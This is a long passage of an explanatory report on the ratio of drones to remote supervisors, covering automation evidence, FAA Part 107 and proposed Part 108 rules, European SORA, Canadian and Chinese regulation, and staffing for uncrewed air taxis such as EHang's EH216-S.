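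Proving that the automation is good enough is difficult. A company needs about three million flight hours without a serious accident to show with 95% confidence that its drones have fewer than one per million hours. A major software change can make much of that evidence out of date. Simulated flights help, but they cover only situations that somebody thought to simulate.

Accident statistics can also hide how much people contribute. According to Pritchett, technical malfunctions occur in roughly 20% of normal commercial flights, and pilots usually deal with them quietly. That figure doesn't transfer to drones, because a remote supervisor has fewer ways to fix a fault than a pilot on board. But before a company stops asking supervisors to watch, it should find out how many problems they have been correcting.

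A supervisor who handles only exceptions also needs to know when one occurs. Pritchett said most automated systems can't detect their own limits and signal that they need help, and Uber's car didn't classify the pedestrian as a pedestrian.

Tested automation is still the better basis for high ratios of drones to supervisors, if the company can show that its drones end flights safely without human help and accepts responsibility when they don't. Without that evidence, safety depends on a supervisor who has little chance of stepping in successfully.

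### The dispute over flying by hand

The FAA's proposed Part 108 rule favours automation. Flight coordinators could order a new speed, height or heading, but they couldn't fly an aircraft by hand with a joystick. The FAA, quoted by DroneXL (2025), says companies already rely more on technology than on human intervention for safety, partly because nobody on board can take control. The FAA also wants to move some responsibility from individuals to organisations as automated systems take over from human pilots.

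The company would have to ensure that its staff meet the requirements. An operations supervisor, separate from the flight coordinator, would have final authority over the safety of all its flights. This should make it harder to put all the blame on a coordinator, but the blame could then fall unfairly on the operations supervisor, since one person can't follow every flight in a large company. In *Clear Words, Safer Skies*, Duquette drew on experience as a licensed aircraft dispatcher to call for more accountability for anyone who makes operational decisions.

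Many drone operators objected to the ban on manual control, arguing that it would remove human intervention as a safety backstop and ground existing operations that rely on skilled pilots, according to a summary of their comments by the law firm DLA Piper (2025). In September, DroneXL (2025) published a counter-proposal that would have kept most of the rule but added an option for low-risk flights. A certificated pilot would be responsible for each of these flights and would fly by hand or use simple preprogrammed routes.

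The objection is strongest for a pilot with one drone. A pilot inspecting a bridge is already watching the drone, flies by hand regularly and can take over at once. A coordinator with 50 drones would have to find the right one, work out which way it was facing and steer it over a delayed link while the other 49 went unwatched. The coordinator would also get little practice, and Pritchett warned that hands-on skills fade when automation does most of the flying. With that many drones, a joystick would add little protection and could make things worse.

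Even so, the operators are right that high-level commands work only if the automation can carry them out. FleetScape's pilots flew drones by hand when satellite navigation failed. A drone that can't be flown by hand needs another way to handle such a failure, such as a second navigation system. A sensible compromise would allow manual control when a pilot oversees only one drone, and require fleets to have an independent backup for landing.

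### Measuring whether supervision works

Companies can measure whether their supervisors make a difference by planting simulated faults in the display during ordinary shifts and counting how many the supervisors detect. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. Some faults should set off no alarm, and some should come late in a quiet shift. The software would have to identify each fault as a test as soon as the supervisor responded, before any command reached a real drone.

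Proving a low miss rate takes many tests. If supervisors detect all 30 planted faults, the company can be 95% confident only that they miss fewer than about one in ten. Showing that they miss fewer than one in a hundred would take about 300 faults, all detected. At one fault per shift, that would take one person more than a year, so the company would need to combine results from several supervisors. Recording how long people look at their screens would be easier but less informative, since some of the best performers in the boredom experiment were often distracted.

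The company should also compare each response time with the time available for that fault. Even if responses take 20 seconds on average and faults allow 60, a supervisor may have taken 50 seconds to respond to a fault that allowed only 30.

The company can check whether an intervention helped by replaying the event in a simulator without it. Some interventions do harm. In Hart's experiment, people who interacted more with the system found targets faster but disrupted the automated tracking. Suppose 1,000 simulated faults cause 20 crashes without a supervisor and 12 with one, and the supervisor's own commands caused three of those 12. The supervisor prevented 11 crashes and caused three, a net reduction of eight.

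These invented results show how the measurements combine:

| Ratio | Faults detected | Detected faults answered in time | Timely answers that improved the outcome | Share of all faults where the supervisor helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:5 | 95% | 98% | 90% | 84% |
| 1:20 | 85% | 90% | 90% | 69% |
| 1:50 | 65% | 75% | 90% | 44% |

A supervisor overseeing 50 aircraft detects most faults, responds to most of those in time and usually improves the outcome after a timely response, but helps with fewer than half of all faults. If tests showed that crashes were just as common with a supervisor as without one, a regulator could reduce the number of aircraft per supervisor until supervision made crashes less common. If it doesn't reduce the number, it should approve the flights only if the automation is safe enough without a supervisor.

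## How regulators limit the number of aircraft per person

Regulators limit the number of aircraft per person in four main ways. They can write a fixed number into a rule, waive that rule for individual companies, make each company responsible for assigning no more aircraft than a person can handle safely, or approve a number that a company has justified in a safety case. The current US rule for small drones limits each pilot to one aircraft, though the FAA can waive this limit. The proposed Part 108 rule would instead rely mainly on making companies responsible for assigning a safe number.

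### What each method requires as proof

A safety case is a structured argument that an operation is safe enough, with evidence for each step. It lists what could go wrong, how the company would prevent or handle each problem, and how it knows these measures work.

| Method | Example | What the company has to prove | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | One drone per pilot under US Part 107 | Only that it stays within the number | The count |
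| Case-by-case waiver | Several drones per pilot under Part 107 | That this operation is safe under the waiver's conditions | The count and the conditions |
| Duty on the operator | Proposed Part 108 | That each person's assignment is safe | The company's reasoning and records |
| Safety case | European authorisations based on a risk assessment | That it has controlled each risk, with stronger evidence for higher risks | Whether the claims still hold in service |

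Suppose a company wants one supervisor to oversee 30 delivery drones. A fixed limit of 20 would rule this out. Under a waiver system, the company would describe its drones, staff and flying area, and the regulator could allow 30 drones in that area only. If the rules only required the company to assign a safe number, it could start with 30 and justify that number when an inspector asked. If the regulator required a safety case, the company would have to show beforehand, perhaps with simulator results, what happens when two of the 30 drones need help at once or the mobile network fails.

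In practice, regulators combine these methods. For example, a waiver application can contain a full safety case, and a regulator can require a company to get approval before relying on its own judgement. The practical difference between the methods is who must produce evidence, and whether they must do so before the flights or after something has gone wrong.

### One aircraft per pilot in the United States

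The FAA's *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2015) proposed the rules that became Part 107, which took effect in August 2016. Section 107.35 bars anyone from flying, commanding or acting as visual observer for more than one drone at a time. This limit made sense for pilots who had to keep their drone in sight, since nobody can reliably watch two drones in different parts of the sky.

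The FAA can waive section 107.35 if it finds that the operation would be safe under the waiver's conditions. Some early waivers went to drone light shows, in which software flies many drones in a set pattern. A published waiver gives the permitted number of aircraft and the conditions, but not the tests that persuaded the FAA, so other companies can't learn from it how to justify the same ratio.

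Delivery companies can't rely on these waivers for paid flights beyond the pilot's sight. They usually get an air carrier certificate under Part 135, the rules for small charter and cargo airlines, and exemptions from requirements written for aircraft with a crew on board. To get an exemption, a company has to explain why it would be in the public interest and why it would either not reduce safety or provide an equal level of safety.

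The FAA's *Section 5. 14 CFR Part 91, UAS Operations*, which covers drone flights under the general operating rules, also limits pilots and observers to one drone at a time unless their authorisation allows more. The high ratios that US delivery companies use are therefore exceptions that the FAA granted individually.

### The duty in proposed Part 108

Section 108.210(b) of the proposal limits the number of aircraft per person. In *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, the aviation lawyer Sarah Nilsson (2025) wrote that a company must not assign a flight coordinator "more aircraft than can be safely managed under normal and emergency conditions". In another summary of the section, she wrote that no flight coordinator may manage more aircraft than they can safely handle, as judged by FAA-approved standards.

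The two versions would assign fault differently. If the duty is about what a company assigns, the company is at fault when it gives a coordinator too many drones. If the duty is about what a coordinator manages, a coordinator who accepts one drone too many might share the blame, even if the company's software assigned it. The reference to approved standards also lets an inspector compare a company's number with an agreed test. Otherwise, the company and the inspector could each have their own idea of what "safely" means.

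The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* explains that the agency would evaluate proposals to fly multiple drones case by case, so the duty doesn't leave everything to the company. The two are compatible if a company first gets approval for a maximum number and then has to assign fewer drones whenever conditions require it, such as in bad weather or when a coordinator is new.

Some in the industry read the proposal as stricter than that. Zoldi reported in *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* that members of an industry panel thought one supervisor could oversee a whole fleet in some approved operations but only one drone in others, even if the drones flew themselves. The panel considered the stricter limit arbitrary because it wouldn't reflect what the automation can do. Small companies will probably struggle to interpret the rule too, since experts who follow it closely disagree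 about whether the limit is one drone or a fleet.

Including emergencies makes the duty much more demanding only if the FAA specifies which emergencies count. Otherwise, a company could honestly defend very different numbers under the same wording. In the earlier landing example, one supervisor could land five drones in time, so the safe number is 5 if a software fault could leave every drone needing a person at once, but 100 if no more than one drone in 20 would ever need one at once.

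The safe number also depends on the coordinator. Neither the coordinator nor the operations supervisor would need an FAA pilot certificate. The Transportation Trades Department, a federation of 39 unions, objected in its letter *FAA Must Prioritize Safety When Allowing “Beyond Visual Line of Sight”* (2025) that five hours of supervised experience would be too little, noting that other commercial flying requires 25. According to DroneXL (2025), the training school Pilot Institute made a similar comparison with dispatchers for crewed aircraft, who need a certificate and 200 hours of training.

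Experience flying by hand may matter less for someone who only gives high-level commands. But low entry requirements make it harder to rely on a single aircraft-per-person ratio for all coordinators. A company that tests its ratio with experienced staff can't assume that someone with five supervised hours could oversee as many aircraft.

### Caps on active aircraft

Part 108 would also cap how many active aircraft a company can have under most types of permit. The caps Nilsson lists include one aircraft for recreational flying and 100 for package delivery. Delivery drones flown under a permit could weigh up to 55 pounds and couldn't carry hazardous materials or fly over the most densely populated areas.

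The cap of 100 active drones applies to the whole company, not to each coordinator. A company with 100 active drones would have a ratio of 1:20 with five coordinators on duty and 1:100 with only one. The cap allows both, but having only one coordinator might break the duty in section 108.210(b). A company with ten drones could also break that duty if its one coordinator could safely handle only five.

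A company that wants a larger fleet would need an operating certificate instead of a permit. The FAA would review its plans more thoroughly and supervise it more closely. The company would also need a training programme and a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing risks. Wing's plan for the Dallas-Fort Worth area, with an average of about 139 drones in the air, would be too large for a delivery permit.

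Fleet caps limit some risks that a ratio can't. If a fault in shared software affects every drone, a company with 100 drones can have at most 100 in trouble at once, however many coordinators it employs. But a cap is a crude safeguard, because ten companies could all use the same supplier's software while each stays within its own cap.

Zoldi's panel objected that some current waivers have no fleet limit, so the permits would be a step backwards for utilities and public safety agencies that already run large fleets. DLA Piper reported a complaint that the proposal had no clear way for companies with BVLOS waivers to move to the new system. A company whose waiver allows many drones per pilot might therefore have to justify that number again. Industry groups wanted the FAA to recognise their safety records, but a good record is evidence only for the number of drones each pilot actually oversaw,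 which may have been far below the permitted maximum.

### A missed deadline

The final rule is late. A 2024 law gave the FAA four months to publish a proposal and another 16 months to finish the rule. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025, nearly 11 months late, so the final rule was due on 7 December 2026. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported the next day that the agency had missed that deadline too. The rule had been with the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews major regulations, since 10 July.

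Until the FAA publishes the final rule, companies in the United States need waivers or exemptions to have one person oversee several drones. The final wording of section 108.210(b) may differ from the proposal.

### Rules in other countries

In Canada, a pilot can operate up to five drones from one control station if the manufacturer designed the system for it, and needs a special certificate from Transport Canada to operate more. This gives small operators a clear rule and lets larger ones make a case for a higher ratio. But the limit is the same whether the drones need constant direction, which could overwhelm the pilot, or fly themselves, which might leave the pilot with almost nothing to do.

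The European Union relies more on safety cases. Most BVLOS flights fall into its "specific" category, in which a company needs an authorisation from its national regulator. For some common types of flight, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published ready-made risk assessments that companies can follow, and several of these allow each pilot only one drone at a time. A company that wants to do something else usually has to carry out its own assessment with a method called SORA (Specific Operations Risk Assessment), developed by an international group of regulators. It works roughly like this:

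1. The company works out the risk to people on the ground from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below.
2. It lowers that risk class if it has suitable protection, such as a parachute.
3. It works out the risk of meeting a crewed aircraft in the planned airspace.
4. The ground and air risks together give the operation a level from I to VI.
5. The level determines how strong the company's evidence must be for each item on a list of safety objectives, covering matters such as training, maintenance and emergency procedures.

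SORA doesn't set a maximum number of drones per person. The number matters mainly in the last step, where one objective is a human factors evaluation of the controls and displays. At the lower levels, the company can base this evaluation on inspection or analysis. Higher levels require a demonstration or simulation, and at the highest an independent expert must witness it. The type of evaluation matters for multi-drone displays because an analysis on paper could easily miss problems like the constant alarms that operators found distracting in Anzen's flight tests.

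The risk classes in SORA describe one aircraft and its surroundings. A drone over a suburb therefore starts with the same risk class whether its supervisor oversees one drone or 50, and the company may need no stronger evidence to get approval for 50. A careful regulator can ask for more evidence, and a Eurocontrol official told NASA's working group that European approvals take the expected workload into account. But this depends more on the regulator's judgement than on SORA.

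The UK's Civil Aviation Authority adopted its own version of SORA in April 2025, so companies there have to justify their ratios in much the same way.

In China, under a national regulation in force since January 2024, many small drones can fly in designated low-altitude airspace without an application for each flight. Operators must still apply if the drones fly as a swarm or if people at several sites share control of them. This requirement alerts the authorities to multi-drone flights but doesn't limit the number of drones per person.

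The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, has little influence on how many delivery drones one person may oversee. Its standards for remotely piloted aircraft mainly concern larger aircraft on international flights, and each country makes its own rules for small drones within its borders. A company that operates in several countries may therefore have to justify the same control room to each country's regulator.

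### How research reaches the rules

The research the FAA has funded on how many drones one person can supervise is well documented, as are its findings, but whether the FAA wrote those findings into a rule is not.

| Source | Documented connection to the FAA | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| ASSURE's A26 project | The FAA funded it | That its findings shaped the proposed duty |
| Anzen's tests and requirements | The FAA paid for them under a contract | That a standards body or the FAA will adopt them |
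| NASA-led working group | An FAA employee co-wrote one of its papers | That the paper influenced the proposal |
| Public comments | The FAA has to consider them | That they will change the limit on drones per person |

ASSURE is a group of universities that does drone research for the FAA. Its A26 project studied the proficiency that pilots need to control several aircraft, which is directly relevant to how many drones a company can safely assign to one pilot. The FAA's funding shows that it wanted an answer, but not that the project affected the rule. Showing that would require a statement from the FAA that cites the findings as a reason for a particular requirement.

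Ljungren submitted Anzen's final report to the FAA in September 2023 and offered its test procedure as a basis for industry standards. The project appeared as background in the February 2025 NASA white paper by Scheff and colleagues, who included Ljungren and Timothy Beglau of the FAA. The FAA published its proposal six months later. The same people clearly knew about both the research and the regulatory problem, but that doesn't show that the research changed the proposal's text.

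The working group that produced the white paper has no power to make rules. It directed its advice on roles and training at government, industry, academia and standards committees, and the paper's recommendations include a part on regulation. The group may be most likely to influence the rules through standards committees, because under Part 108 companies and manufacturers would rely on industry standards for many technical requirements. If the final rule refers to approved standards for the number of drones per coordinator, a committee could turn a procedure like Anzen's into the test that companies have to pass.

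Drone companies have the most practical experience and the most staff to send to the committees that write standards, but they also benefit from a higher limit on aircraft per supervisor. Regulators still have to decide whether to accept the resulting standard, but they need people who understand it well enough to object.

By January 2026 the FAA (2025) had received 1,025,014 comments on its proposal. Most of the public argument was about issues other than limits on drones per person. *Pilots Express Concerns With Part 108 Drone Proposal* (Daleo) reported that pilots' groups objected mainly to drones getting right of way over some crewed aircraft, to weak requirements for detecting aircraft, and to looser training and oversight. When the FAA reopened the comment period in January, it asked for more views on right of way and on the devices aircraft use to broadcast their positions, but not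 on limits per person.

The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association wanted drones flying beyond visual line of sight to detect all aircraft, including ones that don't broadcast their positions. A coordinator would then have less traffic to watch for and could probably oversee more drones. This requirement could therefore make higher ratios of drones to coordinators easier to justify, even if it also made the drones more expensive.

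The comments on staffing disagreed, and none gave a number of drones per person. The Transportation Trades Department wanted more training and pilot-style certification for the people who oversee drones, but didn't say how many drones each person should oversee. Zoldi's panel wanted supervision requirements to reflect how well a company's technology had performed. Duquette came closest to a number, suggesting that the FAA define "scalable" operations as ones that can grow to at least 50 drones controlled at once. That would be a minimum for the whole system, though, and a company could meet it with ten people.

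In a published list of shared concerns, AOPA (2025) also asked the FAA to release the data on drone operations and incidents behind the proposal. The most useful data for assessing ratios would be the number of drones each person was overseeing when something went wrong. The FAA must respond to significant comments when it issues the final rule, and that response will be the best chance to find out what evidence it used.

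### Fixed numbers and performance duties

A fixed limit on drones per supervisor is easy to enforce. An inspector can check compliance by counting the drones in the air and the people responsible for them. The company also knows the limit before it hires staff or designs displays. A supervisor under pressure to take one more drone can cite the limit and refuse, which is harder when the limit is a matter of judgement.

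The main problem is that the right number changes as the drones change. Suppose a regulator wants supervisors to spend no more than 40% of their time helping drones, and each call for help takes a minute:

| Calls per drone | Largest number of drones |
|---|---|
| One every half hour | 12 |
| One an hour | 24 |
| One every two hours | 48 |

A limit of 24 would be right for drones that each call their supervisor once an hour, but needlessly strict if better software halved the calls. If a faulty update doubled them, the limit would be too high, and supervisors could fall behind even while the company complied with the rule. Limits can also remain long after they are set. The US limit of one aircraft per person is still in Part 107 after ten years, and the FAA has kept up with the technology only by granting exceptions.

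A performance duty adjusts automatically, because a company would have to assign fewer aircraft to each supervisor as soon as a faulty update made the work harder. But it's difficult to tell whether the company is doing so, since accidents are too rare to reveal it quickly. If serious accidents happen once per 100,000 flight hours at 1:20 and twice as often at 1:40, a company that flies 100,000 hours a year at 1:40 still has a 41% chance of having no more than one that year. Its record would then be no worse than the average at 1:20.

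After a crash, by contrast, it may seem obvious that the coordinator had too many drones, even if the company had good reasons for its number and was unlucky. A duty that regulators enforce mainly after accidents gives companies little guidance on how to comply and doesn't protect the first victims.

Records could make the duty easier to check. According to the FAA fact sheet, companies would have to record the time and duration of each flight and the names of the staff assigned to it. An inspector could use these records to work out how many drones each coordinator was overseeing at any moment. If one coordinator is named on 90 ten-minute flights that took off at a steady rate over an hour, that person had about 15 drones in the air on average, and the inspector could find the peak from the take-off times.

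Companies would also have to report unplanned landings, malfunctions that send a drone into an unauthorised area, and losses of control or communication. These are much more common than serious accidents, so the FAA could compare how often they happen when coordinators have 10 drones and when they have 30. The comparison could mislead, because busy hours may also have more air traffic, and a flat battery can force a drone to land early regardless of its coordinator's workload. To make the comparison, the FAA would have to ask companies for their staff assignments, which the fact sheet lists among the records they keep, not the information they report.

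On balance, a duty combined with an approved number is better than a duty or a fixed number alone. The company would propose a maximum and the conditions for it, such as the drone model, software version, area and weather, and support it with tests that include emergencies. The approved number would be as easy to enforce as a fixed one, and the duty would still require the company to go lower when its coordinators couldn't cope. The company would have to test again for a new software version or a larger area. Small companies without the money for such tests could use a low default, as in Canada.

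Regulators would have to review many applications, and if they have too few staff, companies will wait months for approval or the reviews will become a formality. A published standard test would help with both problems, since the regulator could check results against a known pass mark instead of judging each company's method from scratch.

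## Whether aircraft carrying passengers need lower ratios

An air taxi with people on board has fewer acceptable ways to end a flight in an emergency than a parcel drone, and its passengers may also need the supervisor's attention. Both are reasons to give each supervisor fewer aircraft. However, air taxis have to meet much stricter safety standards, so they may need help less often. No regulator appears to have published a maximum number of passenger aircraft per remote supervisor.

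### What changes with people on board

A parcel company can plan for the loss of a drone. If a motor fails, the drone can parachute down or ditch in a lake, which works as long as nobody is underneath. Any number of drones can do this at once without a supervisor.

An air taxi must be able to land in a way its passengers will survive. Whole-aircraft parachutes have saved people in light aircraft, but they need height to open. The EH216-S, a two-seat air taxi made by the Chinese company EHang, flies without a pilot at up to 120 metres above the ground. China's aviation regulator, CAAC, lists the aircraft's limits in its *Type Certificate Data Sheet*, which also rules out landing on water, even in an emergency.

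Losing these options can lower the ratio. Suppose a storm forces every aircraft to land within ten minutes, and one in ten needs a supervisor's help to do so, which takes two minutes. If parcel drones can use parachutes instead, none of them needs the supervisor. For air taxis, the earlier formula gives a limit of 10 ÷ (2 × 0.1), or 50 per supervisor. Air taxis may also have less than ten minutes. The EH216-S can fly for 25 minutes, according to People's Daily's *空中的士”飞入现实(探访)* (2025), and has to land with at least a quarter of its battery left. At a steady rate of use, that reserve would last only six to eight minutes.

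Passengers can also fall ill, panic or ask about a strange noise. After a forced landing, somebody has to tell them when it is safe to get out. China presented its safety conditions for one passenger aircraft to ICAO, the UN aviation agency, in *Special Conditions for EHang EH216-S Unmanned Aircraft System* (2022). The conditions require that passengers and remote crew both be able to start a voice call, and that the ground station receive video from the cabin. If supervisors had to watch that video constantly, they could probably oversee only a handful of aircraft, as Asylon's operators did.

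Air traffic control communication is a weaker argument for a passenger-specific ratio. Radio calls can take up most of a supervisor's time, as in Saephan and Sadler's air taxi model, but they depend on the route rather than on whether the aircraft carries passengers. The EH216-S, a passenger aircraft, flies in airspace set aside for it, while the proposed Part 108 rule would let cargo drones into controlled airspace and near airports, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*.

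### How much stricter the failure targets are

The usual target for a large airliner is less than one accident from system failures per 10 million flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how engineers turn this into a target for each part of the design. They assume that about 100 different failure conditions could each cause a fatal accident, and divide the total among them:

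target for each failure condition = 1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion flight hours

EASA planned to apply the same one-in-a-billion figure to air taxis carrying passengers over congested areas. Small drones face different tests:

| Aircraft | Target or test | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Air taxis over congested areas in Europe | Each catastrophic failure condition less than once per billion flight hours | International Federation of Airworthiness |
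| EHang's EH216-S in China | Catastrophic failures "extremely improbable", and never from a single failure | ICAO |
| Drones in Europe's "specific" category | About one death on the ground per million flight hours | SORA |
| Small delivery and inspection drones in the US | Test flights without a crash or loss of control, instead of a failure probability | FAA certification criteria |

The SORA target is a rate of deaths, while the airliner target is a rate of accidents. Most drone crashes kill nobody, so a drone can crash far more often than the SORA figure suggests. If one crash in 100 killed someone, a drone that crashed once every 10,000 hours would still meet the SORA target. An air taxi built to the airliner target would have an accident a thousandth as often as that drone.

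The EH216-S has not flown enough to show that it meets such a target. Xinhua's *Ride the Future｜Passengers share* (2026) puts it at nearly 100,000 flights in 23 countries. The battery allows at most 25 minutes per flight, so the total is at most about 42,000 hours. Even with no accidents, that record would rule out, with 95% confidence, only accident rates above about one per 14,000 hours. Confidence that the aircraft meets the target therefore has to come mostly from analysis of the design.

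### Fewer failures and fewer calls

An aircraft can be safer and still need its supervisor's help just as often. The strictest safety targets apply to failures that could destroy the aircraft, while most requests for help would probably concern weather, traffic, blocked landing sites and passengers.

Backup equipment can increase how often an aircraft needs the supervisor's attention, because there are more parts to fail. The EH216-S has 16 motors. If each failed on average once every 10,000 flight hours (an invented figure), one aircraft would lose a motor every 625 flight hours, and 20 aircraft flying at once would lose one about every 31 hours. The affected aircraft should be able to keep flying, but the supervisor would still have to decide whether to end the flight early.

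Strict standards may help more by making calls for the supervisor's attention less urgent. Under the Chinese conditions, a propulsion failure must not require the remote crew to act immediately, and the aircraft must be able to fly by itself if it loses its data link. A supervisor who is busy with another aircraft then has time to finish.

The effect on the ratio depends on both how often each aircraft calls and how long each call takes. Suppose a call from an air taxi takes four times as long as one from a parcel drone, because the supervisor has to deal with passengers and find a proper landing site. The air taxi then has to call a quarter as often to create the same workload. These invented figures are for one supervisor with 20 aircraft, using the M/M/1 queueing model:

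| | Parcel drones | Air taxis that call less often | Air taxis that call as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight hours between calls, per aircraft | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Average time per call | 5 minutes | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Share of time busy | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| Chance that a call waits more than 5 minutes | 7% | 14% | 61% |
| Calls that wait that long, per 8-hour shift | 1.2 | 0.5 | 9.8 |

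If air taxis call a quarter as often as parcel drones, their longer calls don't require a lower ratio to keep the supervisor's workload the same. Each call is twice as likely to wait more than five minutes, because the supervisor takes longer to finish the previous one, but with a quarter as many calls, fewer wait that long in total. If air taxis call as often as parcel drones, the ratio has to fall from 1:20 to 1:5 to bring the workload back to 17%.

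The table gives every late answer the same weight. If a late answer to a parcel drone usually means losing the drone, and a late answer to an air taxi could kill two people, halving the number of late answers is not enough. A regulator would have to decide how many are acceptable, and would need to know how often urgent calls occur in real service. Nobody seems to have published that rate for passenger aircraft.

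### Whether weight and route matter more

People under the flight path face the same danger whether a falling aircraft is carrying passengers or parcels. *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025) explains that Part 108 would cover uncrewed aircraft of up to 1,320 pounds including payload. The EH216-S weighs at most 620 kg, or about 1,367 pounds. At the same speed, a 1,320-pound aircraft hits the ground with 24 times the energy of a 55-pound delivery drone.

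This is a good argument against treating all cargo aircraft alike, but it doesn't make the passengers irrelevant. Suppose a crash kills both people on board, and compare the average number of deaths with those from an identical cargo aircraft:

| Where it crashes | Deaths with cargo | Deaths with two passengers | How many times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open country | 0.01 | 2.01 | 201 |
| Dense city | 1 | 3 | 3 |

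In a dense city, much of the danger depends on the aircraft's weight and route, so a heavy cargo aircraft needs nearly as much care as an air taxi. Over open country, almost all the danger is to the passengers. China allows the EH216-S to fly only over sparsely populated areas, so on its current routes the risk to people on board is far greater than the risk to people below.

In 2018, the FAA proposed different airworthiness criteria for one uncrewed aircraft, citing its small size, the lack of people on board and the remote places where it would fly. The FAA estimated the danger partly from the aircraft's kinetic energy.

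Higher stakes justify a lower ratio only if giving each aircraft more attention prevents accidents. If a failure requires a response within two seconds, a supervisor will react too late whether overseeing one air taxi or 20. The company would protect passengers better by spending the money for extra supervisors on a second independent control system.

### What regulators have decided

The FAA's proposed Part 108 wouldn't allow uncrewed aircraft to carry people, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). Its requirement to assign each flight coordinator a safe number of aircraft therefore wouldn't apply to air taxis, and a company such as Wisk would need approval under other rules. The proposal grades the danger of the flights it covers much as the weight-and-route argument suggests. Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* describes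 five categories based on the number of people below, with a more demanding certificate for larger, heavier or faster aircraft.

European rules for air taxis have so far concentrated on aircraft with a pilot on board. EASA issued a special standard for small air taxis in July 2019, and its *Introduction of a regulatory framework for the operation of drones* (2024) dealt with crewed air taxi flights. In the United Arab Emirates, the GCAA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2024-10* (2024) similarly covers daytime flights with a single pilot on board. Neither EASA nor the FAA appears to have taken a position in 2025 or 2026 on how many passenger aircraft one remote supervisor may oversee.

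China has gone furthest in certifying uncrewed passenger aircraft. The data sheet for the EH216-S, dated October 2023, requires at least two remote operators, with observers as needed. The aircraft can fly only in daylight and within sight of the remote crew. Even a single aircraft in flight therefore needs two operators, whereas companies want one person to supervise several aircraft.

But the data sheet lists the two operators under the ground control station and gives no maximum number of aircraft, so it is unclear whether a company would need two more operators for a second aircraft. The Chinese conditions require stations that handle several aircraft to show which one the crew is controlling and to warn of conflicting flight plans before take-off. They set no ratio, and the minimum crew depends on workload, including in emergencies such as a lost data link or an operator's collapse.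 If two operators could oversee four aircraft from one station, the ratio would be 1:2.

For comparison, the FAA's 2022 certification criteria for an inspection drone describe a system with up to 20 aircraft per pilot. That drone would also fly within the pilot's sight and over sparsely populated areas, so the route doesn't explain the difference between the two approvals. The passengers, the aircraft's weight or the caution of a first approval may explain it. Chinese licensing does take size into account. China's Ministry of Transport sets different licence requirements for small, medium and large aircraft, and adds requirements for especially risky operations.

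The Chinese approvals also cover less than a full air taxi service. In March 2025, CAAC gave two companies certificates to carry paying passengers in the EH216-S. EHang says that these flights take off and land at the same place, and that the certificates class them as "human-carrying" rather than "passenger transportation". The companies can cancel a sightseeing flight when the weather looks doubtful, which makes the supervisor's job easier than on a scheduled route.

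Regular service has been slow to follow. 闫 (2026), in *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL*, reported in September that EHang had completed over 5,000 pilotless passenger flights in Hefei but had yet to begin commercial operations there. Aviation Week's *EHang Exports Sandbox Model To Vietnam Amid China Delay* refers to "an indefinite regulatory stall at home". The EH216-S is therefore evidence that a regulator will certify a passenger aircraft with no pilot on board, but it provides little evidence of how many such aircraft one person can oversee in daily service.

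### A separate attendant for passengers

A company could divide the job between a flight supervisor and an attendant on the ground who talks to passengers. The supervisor could then watch the weather and traffic without having to answer questions about seat belts.

Suppose each supervisor has 20 air taxis in the air and each flight lasts 15 minutes, for a total of 80 flights an hour. If a passenger makes a three-minute call on one flight in 20, the calls take 12 minutes an hour, or 20% of the supervisor's time. One attendant could answer the calls from 40 aircraft in 40% of their time. Two supervisors and one attendant could then look after 40 air taxis, a ratio of about one person to 13 aircraft. Halving the number of aircraft per supervisor instead would require four supervisors for the same 40 air taxis, and each would still have to answer passengers during a flight emergency.

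The Chinese conditions seem to allow this arrangement. Their definition of remote crew includes people other than the remote operator who take a direct part in the flight, and they require clear limits on each person's authority. But an attendant probably wouldn't count towards the minimum of two, because the data sheet specifies remote operators.

Some calls need both the attendant and the supervisor. If a passenger has chest pains, the attendant can ask about symptoms and call an ambulance, but somebody has to choose a landing site and change the route. Requiring the supervisor's approval could keep the passenger waiting, but if the attendant acts first and the supervisor can only veto, the veto might come too late to stop the aircraft heading for a site that is closed or full. One solution is to let the attendant order a landing only at sites the software has just confirmed are open, and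 to notify the supervisor at the same time.

The attendant also has to know what the aircraft is doing and what the supervisor has ordered, or they might tell passengers to stay seated just after the supervisor has ordered an evacuation. Communication was a problem in Anzen's flight tests even though the crew had no passengers to talk to. A shared display of each aircraft's status and the last instruction to its cabin would reduce how much the attendant and supervisor need to talk during an emergency.

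An event that affects many aircraft at once can overwhelm attendants as well as supervisors. If a storm diverts all 40 air taxis and the attendant spends three minutes with each cabin, the last passengers will wait nearly two hours for an explanation. Passengers would have to learn where they are landing and what to do from recorded announcements played in every cabin at once, leaving the attendant free to deal with cabins where someone is ill or trying to open a door.
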